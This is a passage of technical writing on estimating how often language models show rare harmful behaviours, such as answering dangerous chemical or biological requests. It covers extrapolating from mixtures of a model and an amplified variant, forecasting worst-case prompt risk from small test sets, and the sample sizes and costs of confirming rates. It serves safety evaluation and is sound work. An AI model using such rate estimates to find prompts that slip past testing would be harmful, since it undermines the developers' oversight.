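If a variant of the model shows the behaviour often, a researcher can also mix the two models' token scores in different proportions, measure how the rate falls as the original model's share rises, and extend the trend to a share of 100%. Suppose the rate is 40% when the original's share is 50%, 8% at 60% and 1.6% at 70%. The rate falls fivefold with each 10-point increase, so extending the trend gives an estimate of 0.013% for the original model.

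On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than plain sampling to separate the requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 outputs from those that never did. But ranking requests is easier than measuring their rates. If the rate in the example fell fourfold per step instead of fivefold, from 40% to 10% to 2.5%, the final estimate would be 0.039%, three times as high. 100 outputs per mixture are too few to reliably tell 1.6% from 2.5%. The straight-line trend is also only an observed pattern, and it would fail if the variant and the original showed the behaviour in different ways.

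Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to a much larger set. A company may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive millions, and at least one of those will probably be more likely to produce an unwanted behaviour than any prompt it tested. They estimate the probability of the behaviour on each test prompt, take the ten highest probabilities, and fit a line that predicts how the maximum grows with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then under their rule $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

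For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.0006% ($-\ln Q = 12$) and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.012% ($-\ln Q = 9$). Testing ten times as many prompts multiplied $-\ln Q$ by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast is $e^{-6.75}$, or 0.12%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.63% for the worst in 100,000.

The forecasting method was tested on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. It used a sample of at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method based on the average prompt was too low in 72%. Most of the tests measured the probability that a model would produce one specific text, which is quick to calculate, rather than the rate of a behaviour across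 many wordings. The forecasts also depend on which prompts happen to be in the test set, and they assume users will send prompts of the same kind.

A tenfold error in a forecast may be acceptable when deciding whether a danger needs attention, but it is far too large for comparing two models. If each model's forecast can be off by that much, the forecasts could hide or reverse even a real tenfold difference between the models.

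### Measuring the everyday rate

A difference found with an agent or an amplified model is still a hypothesis. The agent chose prompts that brought the behaviour out, and amplification changed the model, so neither method measures how often users will encounter the behaviour. To estimate that rate, a researcher has to test the original models on a representative set of prompts.

Once the behaviour is identified, the earlier formulas apply, and rare behaviours are still expensive to confirm. Suppose amplification reveals a behaviour in 1 of 30 outputs, and its true rate is 1 in 10,000 in one model and zero in the other. Fewer than 100 amplified outputs are enough to find it, but confirming it takes about 79,000 ordinary outputs from each model. At 443 tokens per output and GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, the two groups would cost about $2,800.

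Knowing the trigger can considerably reduce the number of outputs needed. If the behaviour occurs in 10% of outputs on 0.1% of prompts, about 79 outputs per group on prompts with the trigger will confirm the difference. Converting the result to an everyday rate requires the share of ordinary prompts that contain the trigger, which a program or judge can estimate with little compute and without generating answers to the prompts. The conversion works only if the behaviour doesn't also occur on other prompts.
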